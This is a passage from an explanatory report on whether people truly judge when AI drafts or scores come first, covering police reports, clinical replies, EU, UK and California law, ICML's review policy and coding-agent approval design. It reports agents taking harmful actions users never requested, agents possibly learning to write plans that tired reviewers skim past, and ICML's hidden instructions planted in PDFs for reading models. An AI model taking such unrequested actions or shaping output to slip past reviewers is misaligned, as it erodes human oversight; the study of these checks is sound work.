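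An Axon product manager said that this was deliberate, because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon representative compared the tool to a word processor, since officers don't have to save every version of a report they type. EFF replied that a typed report has one author, while a Draft One report combines text from Axon's system with the officer's changes. This distinction seems right because the officer reads the model's first draft before settling on their own account, while a sentence the officer typed and discarded shows only that they changed their mind.

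Axon also points to its audit log, which records when an officer requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement. EFF found that the log contained little else about the use of Draft One. Some departments could not list the reports that AI had helped to write. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because it required each one to include a disclosure that staff could search for.

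This also makes favourable accounts of the tool hard to assess. Boulder's police chief told the COPS Office, part of the US Justice Department, that he had seen no problems in the programme's first year. He may be right, but without the first drafts he could not have checked how often officers corrected an error or let one through.

Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, decided not to accept any police narrative written with AI assistance. In their memo, they left open the possibility that the technology would become reliable enough. A refusal like this protects the officer's independent account, but it also gives up any improvement a good draft would have made to a badly written report.

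California's SB 524, which the governor signed in October 2025, requires police to disclose when AI wrote all or part of a report and to keep the first draft for as long as the final report. While the bill was pending, EFF pointed out that Draft One, as it then worked, could not comply.

With both versions, a court can see which sentences came from the model and what the officer changed. It still can't tell whether the officer checked an unchanged sentence or skipped it. It also can't see what the officer would have written without the draft, which would require a separate account recorded beforehand. An officer could spend two minutes dictating what they remember into the camera before opening the draft, and the department could keep that recording too. This would be a commit-first design, in which a person records a judgment before seeing the model's. It would preserve the detail that the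 driver's hand was hidden, if the officer remembered it.

The extra two minutes would be easier to justify if the tool saved a lot of time, which is its main selling point. In *No Man's Hand* (2024), a randomized trial with 85 patrol officers and 755 reports, Ian Adams and colleagues found no significant effect on how long a report took to write. Some departments report large savings, and EFF describes the evidence as mixed. Perhaps officers who like the tool save time and others don't, as seems to happen with doctors. A department should measure whether the tool saves its own officers time before it gives up an independent account.

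### Why editing is not a shorter kind of writing

A doctor who writes a reply to a patient's message works out what could be wrong and what the patient should do before choosing the words. When editing an AI draft, the doctor starts with an existing answer and checks whether each sentence is true and suitable. Editing can be quicker because it lets the doctor skip that initial reasoning, which is where they exercise medical judgment.

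Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI's draft suggested that the medication might call for some changes to her diet. Her physician deleted this and asked whether she might be pregnant.

Nothing in the draft was obviously false, and a doctor who checked each sentence against the patient's record could have approved them all. To notice that the question about pregnancy was missing, the doctor had to think about nausea in a 32-year-old woman, as they would have done if the reply box had been empty. Checking a draft against the record can catch a wrong sentence but not a missing one, just as checking the marks on a mammogram doesn't reveal a missing mark.

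Biro and colleagues' results fit this explanation but add little support for it. Fifteen of the 20 doctors failed to flag the diabetic emergency, but at least 13 also missed each of the other errors, including a misspelled drug name visible in the draft. Four errors are too few to compare the two kinds. A better test would be to remove a sentence from some drafts, falsify the same sentence in others, and count how often doctors repair each.

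*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the Dartmouth report, measures both kinds of repair by comparing drafts with clinicians' replies to the same messages. Precision is the share of the draft that a clinician could keep, and recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contained. The figures below are averages for three small language models on 300 real patient messages, for which paid clinicians had written ideal replies.

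| | Models without extra training | Models trained on clinicians' priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the draft that a clinician could keep | 7% | 13% |
| Share of the clinician's reply already in the draft | 26% | 18% |
| Combined score (F1) | 0.10 | 0.14 |

These drafts are poor, because a clinician would have to delete 93% of an ordinary one and still write about three quarters of the ideal reply. Part of the gap comes from differences between clinicians, who might also rewrite each other's replies heavily. The models were also far smaller than the leading ones, although hospitals may prefer small models that can run on their own computers.

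Training raised the combined score, F1, because the drafts contained less that clinicians would delete. But the drafts also contained less of what clinicians would have written. F1 gives the same weight to a sentence that must be deleted as to one that must be added. If doctors notice an unnecessary sentence more easily than a missing one, a model can get a higher F1 score while its drafts become more dangerous to sign.

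Seegmiller and colleagues also found that drafts covered the right subjects much more often than they included the right content. Without extra training, the models' drafts touched on 74% of the themes in the ideal replies, such as medication or follow-up care. This could make omissions harder to spot, because a draft with a paragraph about medication can look complete even if it leaves out the most important question. The models were particularly weak at asking patients questions.

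Tim Burdick, a family doctor and one of the researchers, told Dartmouth that colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that a draft helps substantially only if the doctor has to change less than 30% of it. That is a sensible rule for saving time, but the amount of editing is a poor guide to safety, because the question about pregnancy is only one short sentence.

### Decide first, then draft

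A hospital could adapt Draft One's blanks by having the model leave the medical decision to the doctor. For the patient with the sore calf, the doctor would first choose "see today", "routine appointment", "advice only" or "need more information", and the model would then write the reply. If a doctor handles 20 messages a day and each choice takes five seconds, this adds less than two minutes a day. It might save time overall, because the doctor would no longer read drafts built on the wrong decision.

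The drawback is that if a doctor picks "advice only" for a child in a diabetic emergency, the model would write a fluent, reassuring letter. The model should therefore also be able to object, as a critiquing system does, by pointing out that the symptoms could be ketoacidosis before it writes anything. None of the studies of patient messages above tested this arrangement. Doctors would make the decision that caused most of the harmful drafts in Chen and colleagues' study, and the model would do the part they wanted help with.

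## Rules that require the judgment to be a person's own

A hospital can choose whether its doctors decide before a model drafts an answer. But when an organization uses software to decide loan or job applications, the law may require a person to take a real part in the decision. Courts and regulators then have to distinguish someone who judged the case from someone who only approved the software's answer.

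### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions about people that rest "solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from assessing human behaviour by automated processing alone. Under the GDPR, an organization may make such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. When the organization relies on a contract or consent, the person can also request human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

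Under guidelines that European data protection authorities issued in 2017, an employer can't avoid these duties by paying someone to click "reject" whenever the software recommends it. The human involvement must be more than a token gesture.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in its December 2023 SCHUFA judgment, *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. According to the law firm TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, SCHUFA argued that it had made no automated decision because the bank was responsible for accepting or rejecting her. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

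Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, gives two reasons for the ruling. First, the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". Second, the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. The judges worried that if only the bank counted as making the decision, applicants could ask only the bank, which doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

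This reasoning applies to pre-drafting because the court considered what determined the outcome, not only who announced it. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, human involvement at the banks made no difference if staff followed the score for almost all applications. A loan officer who does this is like the hiring manager who signs the score of 7 that an agent has already entered in the form. The law might likewise treat a company that sells suitability scores to employers as the one making the decisions.

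The court put no number on "strongly", and the obvious number can mislead. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications.

| Invented figures | Low score | Good score |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 800 |
| Bank refuses | 194 | 300 |
| Bank lends | 6 | 500 |

An auditor has to calculate separately, for each kind of recommendation, how often the bank's decision matches the score. The bank refuses 97% of people with a low score, so the score almost always determines their outcome, while people with good scores get a closer look. The overall match rate of 69% (694 of 1,000 cases) obscures this difference and makes the bank's judgment look independent.

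Even 97% could come from loan officers who read every file and find that people with low scores can't afford the loan. The SCHUFA test doesn't distinguish good reasons from automation bias. That is defensible for a rule meant to give applicants access to an explanation, since they need one either way, but it makes the test a poor way to tell whether a particular officer judged a particular application.

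Article 22 also doesn't cover most of the decisions in the earlier experiments. The farming cooperative's choice between yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost is not a decision about a person, so no one would have a right to object if an agent made it. Where the article does apply, it doesn't limit when a lender may see the score, so a loan officer can look at it first as long as they then take a real part in the decision.

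### The British test

The UK has kept this idea but changed the rules based on it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Organizations must also consider how far they reached the decision by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone or predict their behaviour. Since February 2026, organizations may let software make most significant decisions alone if they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

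The same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions do not count as "entirely automated" if the process includes an opportunity for a human to accept, reject or influence them, apparently even if no one uses it.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance in March 2026 titled *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under this guidance, the reviewer must be able to influence the outcome and have the authority to change it. They must also understand the system's logic and limitations, take the relevant data into account, and assess the decision while they can still affect the outcome. They must do this for every person, so spot checks don't count, and the organization should record how they were involved.

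The draft requires the person to act before the organization applies the decision, but it doesn't require them to form a view before they see the software's answer. In an example from the ICO's recruitment report, *Meaningful human involvement*, a tool ranks candidates and a recruiter then weighs its recommendations against the candidates' answers and CVs. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, even though the example assumes the recruiter hasn't formed a view first. By that standard, the veterinary radiologists who saw the AI's findings with the image would pass as easily as those who answered first.

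The same report covers hiring where there are too many candidates for managers to read every application closely. Most employers told the ICO that their tools only supported decisions, because managers looked at the scores and chose whom to advance, but the evidence often suggested otherwise. In the ICO's case study, a manager sees each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green rating. The manager reads the green candidates' answers, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Legally, the manager made the decisions on the green candidates, but the software rejected the red ones, even though the manager clicked on both.

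The American advocacy group EPIC (2026) fears that the law leaves a loophole in which a person presses a button while the system makes all the meaningful decisions. In principle, the ICO's criteria close this loophole, since that person has no real involvement. But someone has to discover that this is happening, and rejected candidates can't tell from the rejection email how long the manager spent reading their answers.

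A token reviewer can leave the candidate worse off than no reviewer, because the right to human intervention applies only when the decision was solely automated. A candidate rejected by software can ask for a person to look at the application, but may never learn of that right if the employer wrongly claims that a manager decided.

### California and the EU AI Act

California's privacy regulator finalized rules in 2025, and the duties on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027. These duties cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. They don't apply to a business if a person knows how to interpret the technology's output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

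This demands more than a signature, because the reviewer has to analyse something. But it assumes that the reviewer sees the AI's output, and it doesn't limit when. An earlier draft would have come closer to regulating pre-drafting, since it also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a person's decision. The regulator dropped that part, so the final rules don't cover a score that strongly influences a manager who really does study the file.

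Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, including many used for hiring and credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output, a tendency the article calls automation bias. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

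The experiments suggest that awareness is a modest safeguard. Warning people about slanted autocomplete did not change its effect, and the physicians in Pakistan followed errors planted in ChatGPT's output even after a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. Article 14 requires oversight to be proportionate to the risk, which leaves room for stronger measures. A hospital or employer could argue that this calls for a commit-first design in some cases, but the article doesn't require one.

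Its most specific rule concerns systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in camera footage. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Separate confirmation keeps the second person from adopting the first one's verdict. But both start from the match the system proposed, so they could easily make the same mistake.

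Under the Act's original text, Article 14 would begin to apply to uses such as hiring and credit on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest, so employers should check the amended text before relying on the original date.

### A conference that barred the model's opinion

Some academic conferences have gone further than these laws by forbidding reviewers to ask for a model's judgment at all. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which relies on volunteers to review submitted papers, adopted two policies on large language models for 2026. Policy A banned their use in reviewing, except for incidental use through tools such as search engines and spelling checkers, while Policy B allowed reviewers to use them for some tasks.

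Under Policy B, ICML let reviewers give the paper to a model that kept it confidential, ask about unfamiliar concepts, search for related work and polish the finished review. They could not ask the model for a summary, the paper's strengths and weaknesses, an outline of the review or questions for the authors. In the suggested workflow, the reviewer reads the paper with the model's help and then, without the model, writes a summary, the strengths and weaknesses, and an overall judgment with three main reasons. After that, the reviewer uses the model to improve the wording.

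Of the rules here, this rule comes closest to the designs researchers have tested. Unlike in a commit-first design, the model never gives its verdict, so the verdict can't anchor the reviewer afterwards. But the reviewer also loses the chance to have the model catch a mistake in their reasoning.

The separation isn't perfect. Reviewers may ask the model how a paper overlaps with earlier work, and the answer could largely determine whether they consider the paper original. Polishing a review can also change "I doubt that this experiment is large enough" to "the experiment is inadequate". ICML warns reviewers to watch for embellishments.

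In *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025), the conference's chairs explain why they didn't simply ban models. (This is a different Agarwal from the one in the radiology and fact-checking studies.) They surveyed past reviewers on two policies close to the final ones. About 40% strongly preferred a complete ban and about 30% strongly preferred the permissive policy. Around 40% also reported that losing help with writing would hamper them and might make them stop reviewing. These percentages are rough, because only 74 of the 500 people contacted for the second survey replied, and people who feel strongly are probably more likely to answer. Still, if many reviewers left, those who remained would have to review more papers, which could easily harm the judgment the ban was meant to protect.

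Authors could insist on Policy A for their papers if they were willing to follow it when reviewing. Nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to work under Policy A.

### How ICML caught violations

The organizers hid instructions in every paper's PDF that told a language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew each paper's phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any given pair was less than one in ten billion. If both phrases appeared in a review, the reviewer had almost certainly given the PDF to a model and pasted in some of its output. A person checked every flagged review in case the reviewer had found the hidden text and was only mentioning it.

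*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use models. ICML deleted those reviews. Each paper submitted to ICML had to name one of its authors as a reviewer, and 398 of those reviewers had broken the rule, so ICML rejected their 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. Of the 506 people, 51 had used models in more than half of their reviews, and ICML removed those 51 as reviewers.

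The chairs put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at one in 10,000. But the 795 flagged reviews are a minimum, because the method could miss some. Most models followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time in tests, but not always, and a reviewer could defeat the method by rewriting the model's text or removing the instructions. The flagged reviews made up about 1% of all reviews, and that total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use models, so the rate among those who had promised not to must have been higher.

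The method detects copied text but can't show whether the reviewer made their own judgment. A reviewer could ask a model whether to accept a paper, adopt its verdict and write the review in their own words, and the hidden phrases would never appear. Another reviewer could study the paper for a day, reach a firm view, and then upload the PDF with their notes and ask for better English. The phrases could well appear in that review. Both reviewers would have broken Policy A, so punishing the second would be consistent with the rules, but the first would have done more of what the rules were meant to prevent. The chairs stress that they were not judging the quality of the flagged reviews or anyone's intentions.

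This also makes Policy B harder to enforce. Reviewers may upload a paper to a model and use it to polish their text, so signs of model use don't prove a violation. The chairs acknowledged before the conference that they couldn't realistically enforce some parts of the policy and would have to trust reviewers.

The penalty also affected other people. Co-authors who had reviewed nothing had their papers rejected, and organizers had to look for replacement reviewers. ICML also reserved the right to assign some reviewers to the two policies at random and compare the results. Unlike a count of violations, this comparison could show whether access to a model changes papers' scores.

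### Witness statements in New South Wales

The Supreme Court of New South Wales, in Australia, adopted an even stricter rule for evidence. Its practice note on generative AI, in force since February 2025, bars using it to generate affidavits, witness statements and character references, or to strengthen, dilute or rephrase a witness's evidence. Each of these documents must state that nobody used AI to generate it. Experts need the court's permission before using AI to draft a report. Lawyers may still use it for tasks such as summarizing documents and preparing chronologies, and for written arguments if they verify the contents.

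The ban on rephrasing is the main difference from ICML's Policy B, and it makes sense for testimony. If a witness writes, "I think the van was going quite fast," a model might tidy this into "The van was travelling at high speed." That removes the witness's doubt, which is part of the evidence. A model can improve a reviewer's English without changing their opinion of a paper, because the reviewer can check the new wording against the paper. A witness can check it only against their memory, and may come to remember the tidier version.

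California's SB 524 lets police officers start from an AI draft but requires that the draft be kept for later inspection. The New South Wales rule is meant to prevent any such draft. This helps keep the account the witness's own, but it also rules out any help a model could offer a witness who struggles to write clearly.

The rule can't guarantee an independent memory, though. A witness might discuss the accident with a chatbot for an hour and then write every word of the statement alone. In Koehler and Beauregard's experiment, people who had seen someone else's answer could not fully reconstruct what they would have guessed without it, and a witness may not do better. Lawyers have also long drafted statements for witnesses to sign, and the practice note's ban on a model supplying the words doesn't stop a lawyer from suggesting them.

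The court can't look for hidden phrases, because the witness doesn't start from a document the court controls. It relies mostly on the disclosure and on cross-examination, where a lawyer can ask the witness to describe the van again without the statement. This tests whether the witness can support the account, which is closer to what the court needs to know than whether a model wrote the sentence.

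### Proving that a person judged

Companies often have to show that their reviewers did more than agree with the software. In a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated, the company told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that staff in Kraków had investigated each suspected fraud by hand. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court found Uber had not shown the investigations to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". The burden of proof was on Uber rather than the drivers, who could hardly have proved what went on in the reviewers' heads.

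The largest penalty came in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, partly for automatically deactivating drivers between 2018 and 2022 over suspected fraud or low ratings. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber has ended the violations and appealed. The authority treated these decisions as fully automated, which made the case easier than one involving a human reviewer. The fine therefore gives companies a strong reason to add a reviewer but little guidance on how carefully that person must review each decision.

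Regulators can't rely on companies' own descriptions of human involvement. In a government survey cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84% of organizations using AI reported checking its output, and 67% reported significant checking. The employers in the ICO's recruitment study also believed that their managers were meaningfully involved.

Approval rates alone don't show whether reviewers used their own judgment, because a careful reviewer and a careless one can agree with the software equally often. The ICO took a more sensible position in 2019, quoted in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). It held that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the software's outputs and "cannot demonstrate they have genuinely assessed them". A fixed target for disagreement would be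 worse, because managers expected to overrule 5% of recommendations could reverse every twentieth one without reading it.

The time spent on each case can sometimes show that a person didn't use their own judgment, but it can't prove that they did. If a manager rejects 115 applicants in ten minutes, they spend about five seconds on each, which is too little to read an application. If each application was open for three minutes, the manager may have read it carefully or answered email instead. Some experts also judge familiar cases very quickly, so applying a minimum time suited to job applications could lead to the wrong conclusion that a radiologist hadn't used their own judgment.

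Planted errors offer better evidence. Suppose an employer adds ten invented applications to the pile, each from a well-qualified candidate whom the software has marked for rejection. A manager who reads only half of the files, chosen at random, would catch nine or more of the ten about 1% of the time (11 chances in 1,024). Ten cases are enough to tell this manager from one who reads everything and notices the mistakes. But the result shows only the manager's general habits, not whether they read the file of a particular candidate who later complains. The test also requires a clear mistake, so it can't cover choices between two equally good candidates.

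For those choices, the best available record is probably a short judgment that the person writes before seeing the AI's, with reasons that refer to the file. In its draft, the ICO already asks for a record of human involvement, and a time-stamped first judgment would be much harder to dismiss as symbolic than a ticked box. A determined manager could still make one up, or get it from another AI tool on their phone.

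### When a permissive rule is better

Because real review is slow and sham review is hard to detect, an openly automated decision can be better than one that is human in name only. At three minutes per file, a manager needs almost six hours to review the 115 applicants whom the agent would reject. If the employer openly lets the agent reject them, and 12 ask for a human review that takes 15 minutes each, the manager needs three hours. Those 12 also get a closer review than they would have had at three minutes per file.

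This works less well when a mistake is hard to undo. EPIC points out that while people gather evidence and wait for an answer, the employer may give the job to someone else. Many people with good grounds to complain also won't do so. An employer could reduce the harm by keeping the vacancy open until the reviews are finished and having managers read a random sample of uncontested rejections.

A strict ban is easier to justify when the institution needs the person's own view. A court needs to know what a witness saw, so a more fluent account from a model is no substitute. A bank mostly wants to know who will repay, and a good score may predict that better than a loan officer can. Peer review falls between these cases, since authors want their errors found by any means but also want a fellow researcher to decide whether the work matters. ICML's Policy B roughly follows this division by reserving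 that decision for reviewers, but it also bars the model from pointing out errors, where its help might have been most useful.

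## How coding agents ask people for approval and answers

In everyday software work, the design of a dialog box largely determines how much judgment a person exercises. Coding agents consult their users in four main ways. In each, the agent writes most of what the user reads, and the user's part ranges from making a considered decision to pressing a single key.

### Four ways to ask

Coding agents most often ask people for input through a permission prompt. According to Anthropic, Claude Code in Manual mode stops before most actions that would edit files, run commands or reach the network, and shows the user the action. The user can approve it, change it, refuse it with an explanation, or tell the agent to stop asking about similar commands.

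Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which it explores the project and writes a plan without editing the source code. The user can approve the plan and let the agent continue under an automated check, approve it but review each edit, or send it back for more planning. They can also rewrite the plan in a text editor.

When a task has several valid approaches, the agent can ask a multiple-choice question. Anthropic explains that Claude writes both the questions and the options, and can ask up to four questions at a time, each with two to four options. Users can type their own answer instead. Questions normally stay open until someone answers, but users can set a timeout of one, five or ten minutes, after which Claude proceeds on its own judgment.

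Some agents also recommend an option. The documentation of OpenClaw, another AI agent, tells the model to ask only about decisions that belong to the user, and to list its preferred option first, labeled as recommended. The model is therefore told to suggest answers to the kind of decision that is reserved for people. In the documentation's example, the user's answer is recorded as "Staging (Recommended)" (staging is a test copy of a system), so the record includes the agent's advice as part of the user's answer.

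The fourth way is a form. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to other software, sets out its rules for forms in *Elicitation* (2026). A program can ask the user for text, numbers, yes-or-no answers or choices from a list, and can give each field a default value. Software that supports defaults should fill them in before the user sees the form. According to the proposal that added defaults, forms without them made more work for users, for example when replying to an email. Although saving work is a good reason to prefill a time zone, it is a poor reason to prefill a judgment reserved for a person.

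| Way of asking | What the agent or program supplies | What a careful user adds | Least the user can do to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | One action | Whether the action is safe here | Press a key |
| Plan | The whole approach | Whether the approach serves the purpose | Press a key |
| Multiple-choice question | The question, the options and sometimes a recommendation | A preference, and any missing option | Pick the first option |
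| Form with defaults | The fields and a value for each | A check of every value | Submit the form |
| Form without defaults | The fields | The values | Enter a value |

Under the MCP rules, users must be able to change the values before sending them, and to decline or close the form. If they accept, the reply contains only the values and does not show which ones they typed. A risk score of 50 that a manager reached after an hour's thought looks the same as a 50 that was already in the box. A designer can avoid this by leaving out the default and marking the field as required, which the standard allows.

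### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who click through many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic made this mode the default for most subscribers in August 2026 and published its reasons in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

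Users had been approving 97% of permission prompts. That alone doesn't show carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would do the same if 3% of the commands were bad. To find out how many bad commands people let through, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. (Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.)

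The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding a human reviewer to the classifier would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. They caught six, perhaps because the commands the classifier missed also looked the most ordinary to people.

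Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, proposes the same decline in vigilance as a hypothesis for others to test. Fatigue is the natural explanation, but Anthropic does not report whether the vendor randomly assigned the position of the dangerous command. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start.

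Anthropic used these figures to justify a product change, and the experiment has gaps that favour the change. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so they had less reason than a developer with a live database to read the prompts. The company also doesn't report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in the experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

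Its data from real use support the same conclusion, but more weakly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode included a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The company did not randomly assign people to the two modes, so people may have used them for different work. Still, the 13.6% figure would be reassuring only if the artificial setting accounted for much of the result. Anthropic continues to recommend that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, meaning the systems that customers use.

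Besides fatigue, people approve bad commands because some prompts don't show what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Approving a request to run a script called "setup.py", for example, authorizes whatever code the script contains, which even a rested, careful user can't judge from the prompt.

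In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. Anthropic also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. For many users, the realistic alternative to an automated check was therefore no check.

### Why people reject more plans than commands

Users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, 13 times the rate for permission prompts. This is probably partly because people think about plans but click through prompts. A plan also arrives only once, before the agent has done much work, and concerns something the user knows about. Someone who asked for a way to export invoices can see at once that the agent plans to produce spreadsheets when the accountant needs PDFs, but may have no idea whether a particular shell command is safe.

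But plans may also deserve rejection more often. A routine command to list files is nearly always acceptable, whereas a plan for a new feature can easily get some detail wrong. A user who likes nearly all of a plan may still reject it by choosing "keep planning" to add one requirement. And people who ask for plans may be more careful or have harder tasks. The 39% shows that people often use plans to change what the agent will do, but it doesn't measure how closely they read the plans.

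Interviews suggest that many people don't closely read the plans coding agents ask them to approve. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners for *Waypoint*, and six described skimming plans, limiting their reading time or passing straight through the review. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or inspect the result later. Reading less of a plan can be a sensible use of time. One practitioner spent less than five minutes on a plan but then checked the code line by line. Another skipped a section and later estimated that reading it would have saved 30 minutes. Felder and colleagues also cite HULA, a system that requires engineers to approve a plan before any coding starts. Engineers using it approved 82% of the plans.

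Waypoint, built by Felder and colleagues, tries to direct a developer's attention to the parts of a plan that need it. The plan lists its assumptions and shows which ones the agent found evidence for in the code and which it merely asserts. It also lists the alternatives the agent rejected, and hides most of the technical detail until the developer opens it. Some checks, such as whether a page looks right, require a person's decision, and the agent can't mark them as passed. Each round of review leaves a read-only copy of the plan and the developer's comments.

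In a study, 16 developers planned one feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. With Waypoint, their comments dealt more with what the software should do and how to verify it, and less with how the plan was presented. They also reported more control over the agent's planned work and spent longer reviewing it.

Waypoint shows developers the agent's assumptions and decisions, and treats each one as accepted unless the developer rejects it. Felder and colleagues chose this design because requiring confirmation for each one could lead developers to click automatically, as they do with permission prompts. Designers have to balance wearing users out with questions about everything against letting the agent make most of the decisions itself.

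### What an automated check can take over

If a command would delete a customer database that nobody meant to touch, the right answer is to stop it. Because approval questions like this have right answers, Anthropic could count how many dangerous commands people and the classifier caught. The person's judgment matters here only for catching mistakes, so a company can reasonably give the job to whichever does better.

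Choosing whether to release a feature now or first make it easier for blind people to use is different from approving a routine command. Both options may be safe, and counting correct answers could not show that a classifier chooses better than the people responsible for the product. The classifier can check whether an action fits what the user asked for, but not whether the user should have wanted it. The experiment with the testers is therefore a good reason to stop asking people about routine commands, but it provides almost no evidence about who should choose the goals.

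Requests for approval and requests for answers are hard to separate in practice. Anthropic notes that auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask what the user wants, unless the user's instructions explicitly call for such questions. A team that turns on auto mode to block dangerous commands may therefore also get fewer questions about its preferences. The team can correct this by listing in its standing instructions the decisions that the agent must always bring to a person.

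### Proposals for keeping reviewers alert

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. People who mostly approve an agent's work get less practice doing it themselves and lose track of what the agent is doing, so they are badly placed to step in when it fails. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to write plans that are easy to skim rather than good.

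Their paper collects proposals from research on automation and adds two of its own, but it reports no new experiment. Some of these proposals have much stronger evidence than others.

| Proposal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Have people record a view before they see the agent's | Several experiments outside coding, with fewer AI errors accepted in some and some good advice lost |
| Let people choose whether and when to see the agent's answer | Experiments with the public, with mixed results |
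| Ask what assumption an approval rests on | One experiment with AI writing plans, with no clear benefit over asking nothing |
| Have software check what needs no human judgment | Anthropic's experiment with planted commands |
| Plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them | Studies of airport baggage screeners |
| Give reviewers breaks and move them between tasks | Research on attention and on supervising drones |
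| Track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise | None, a new proposal |
| Track whether an agent's style changes as its reviewer tires | None, a new proposal |

In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment on assumptions, participants found it more helpful to imagine a step going wrong than to look for assumptions, but those who imagined a step going wrong accepted more of the flawed plans. Asking staff which measure they prefer is therefore a poor way to choose one.

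Airports have long tested screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage, and researchers have studied how well the results measure a screener's performance. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's test worked in much the same way, so a company could run a similar test on its own developers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses planted errors should take a break, change tasks or get more training.

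They also propose measures for the organization, such as regular practice without AI and making sure reviewers don't profit from approving the work. These measures are sensible, but evidence that skills fade doesn't show that a particular exercise restores them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may adapt to whatever their employer measures.

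### A release decision, worked through

The following example is an illustration. The company and its figures are invented, and none of the studies above tested the whole arrangement.

A company makes appointment software for clinics. Its coding agent has finished a feature that copies appointments into patients' own calendars, and the head of product has to decide whether to release it on Friday. Forty clinics want to start using it on Monday. One test still fails because patients who have recently changed time zones may get reminders at the wrong hour. This affects about 300 of 75,000 patients (0.4%). The tests can establish these facts, but not whether meeting the clinics' deadline is worth the risk that some patients will miss an appointment.

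1. The agent runs the tests and collects the evidence. An automated check reviews its commands, so the head of product sees no permission prompts.
2. The agent writes down what it would do and why. The software locks this view and records the time. The agent has not seen the head of product's answer, so it can't copy it.
3. The head of product reads the evidence, which includes the failed test, the number of patients affected, the clinics' requests and the time needed to undo the release. It contains no recommendation and no overall risk score.
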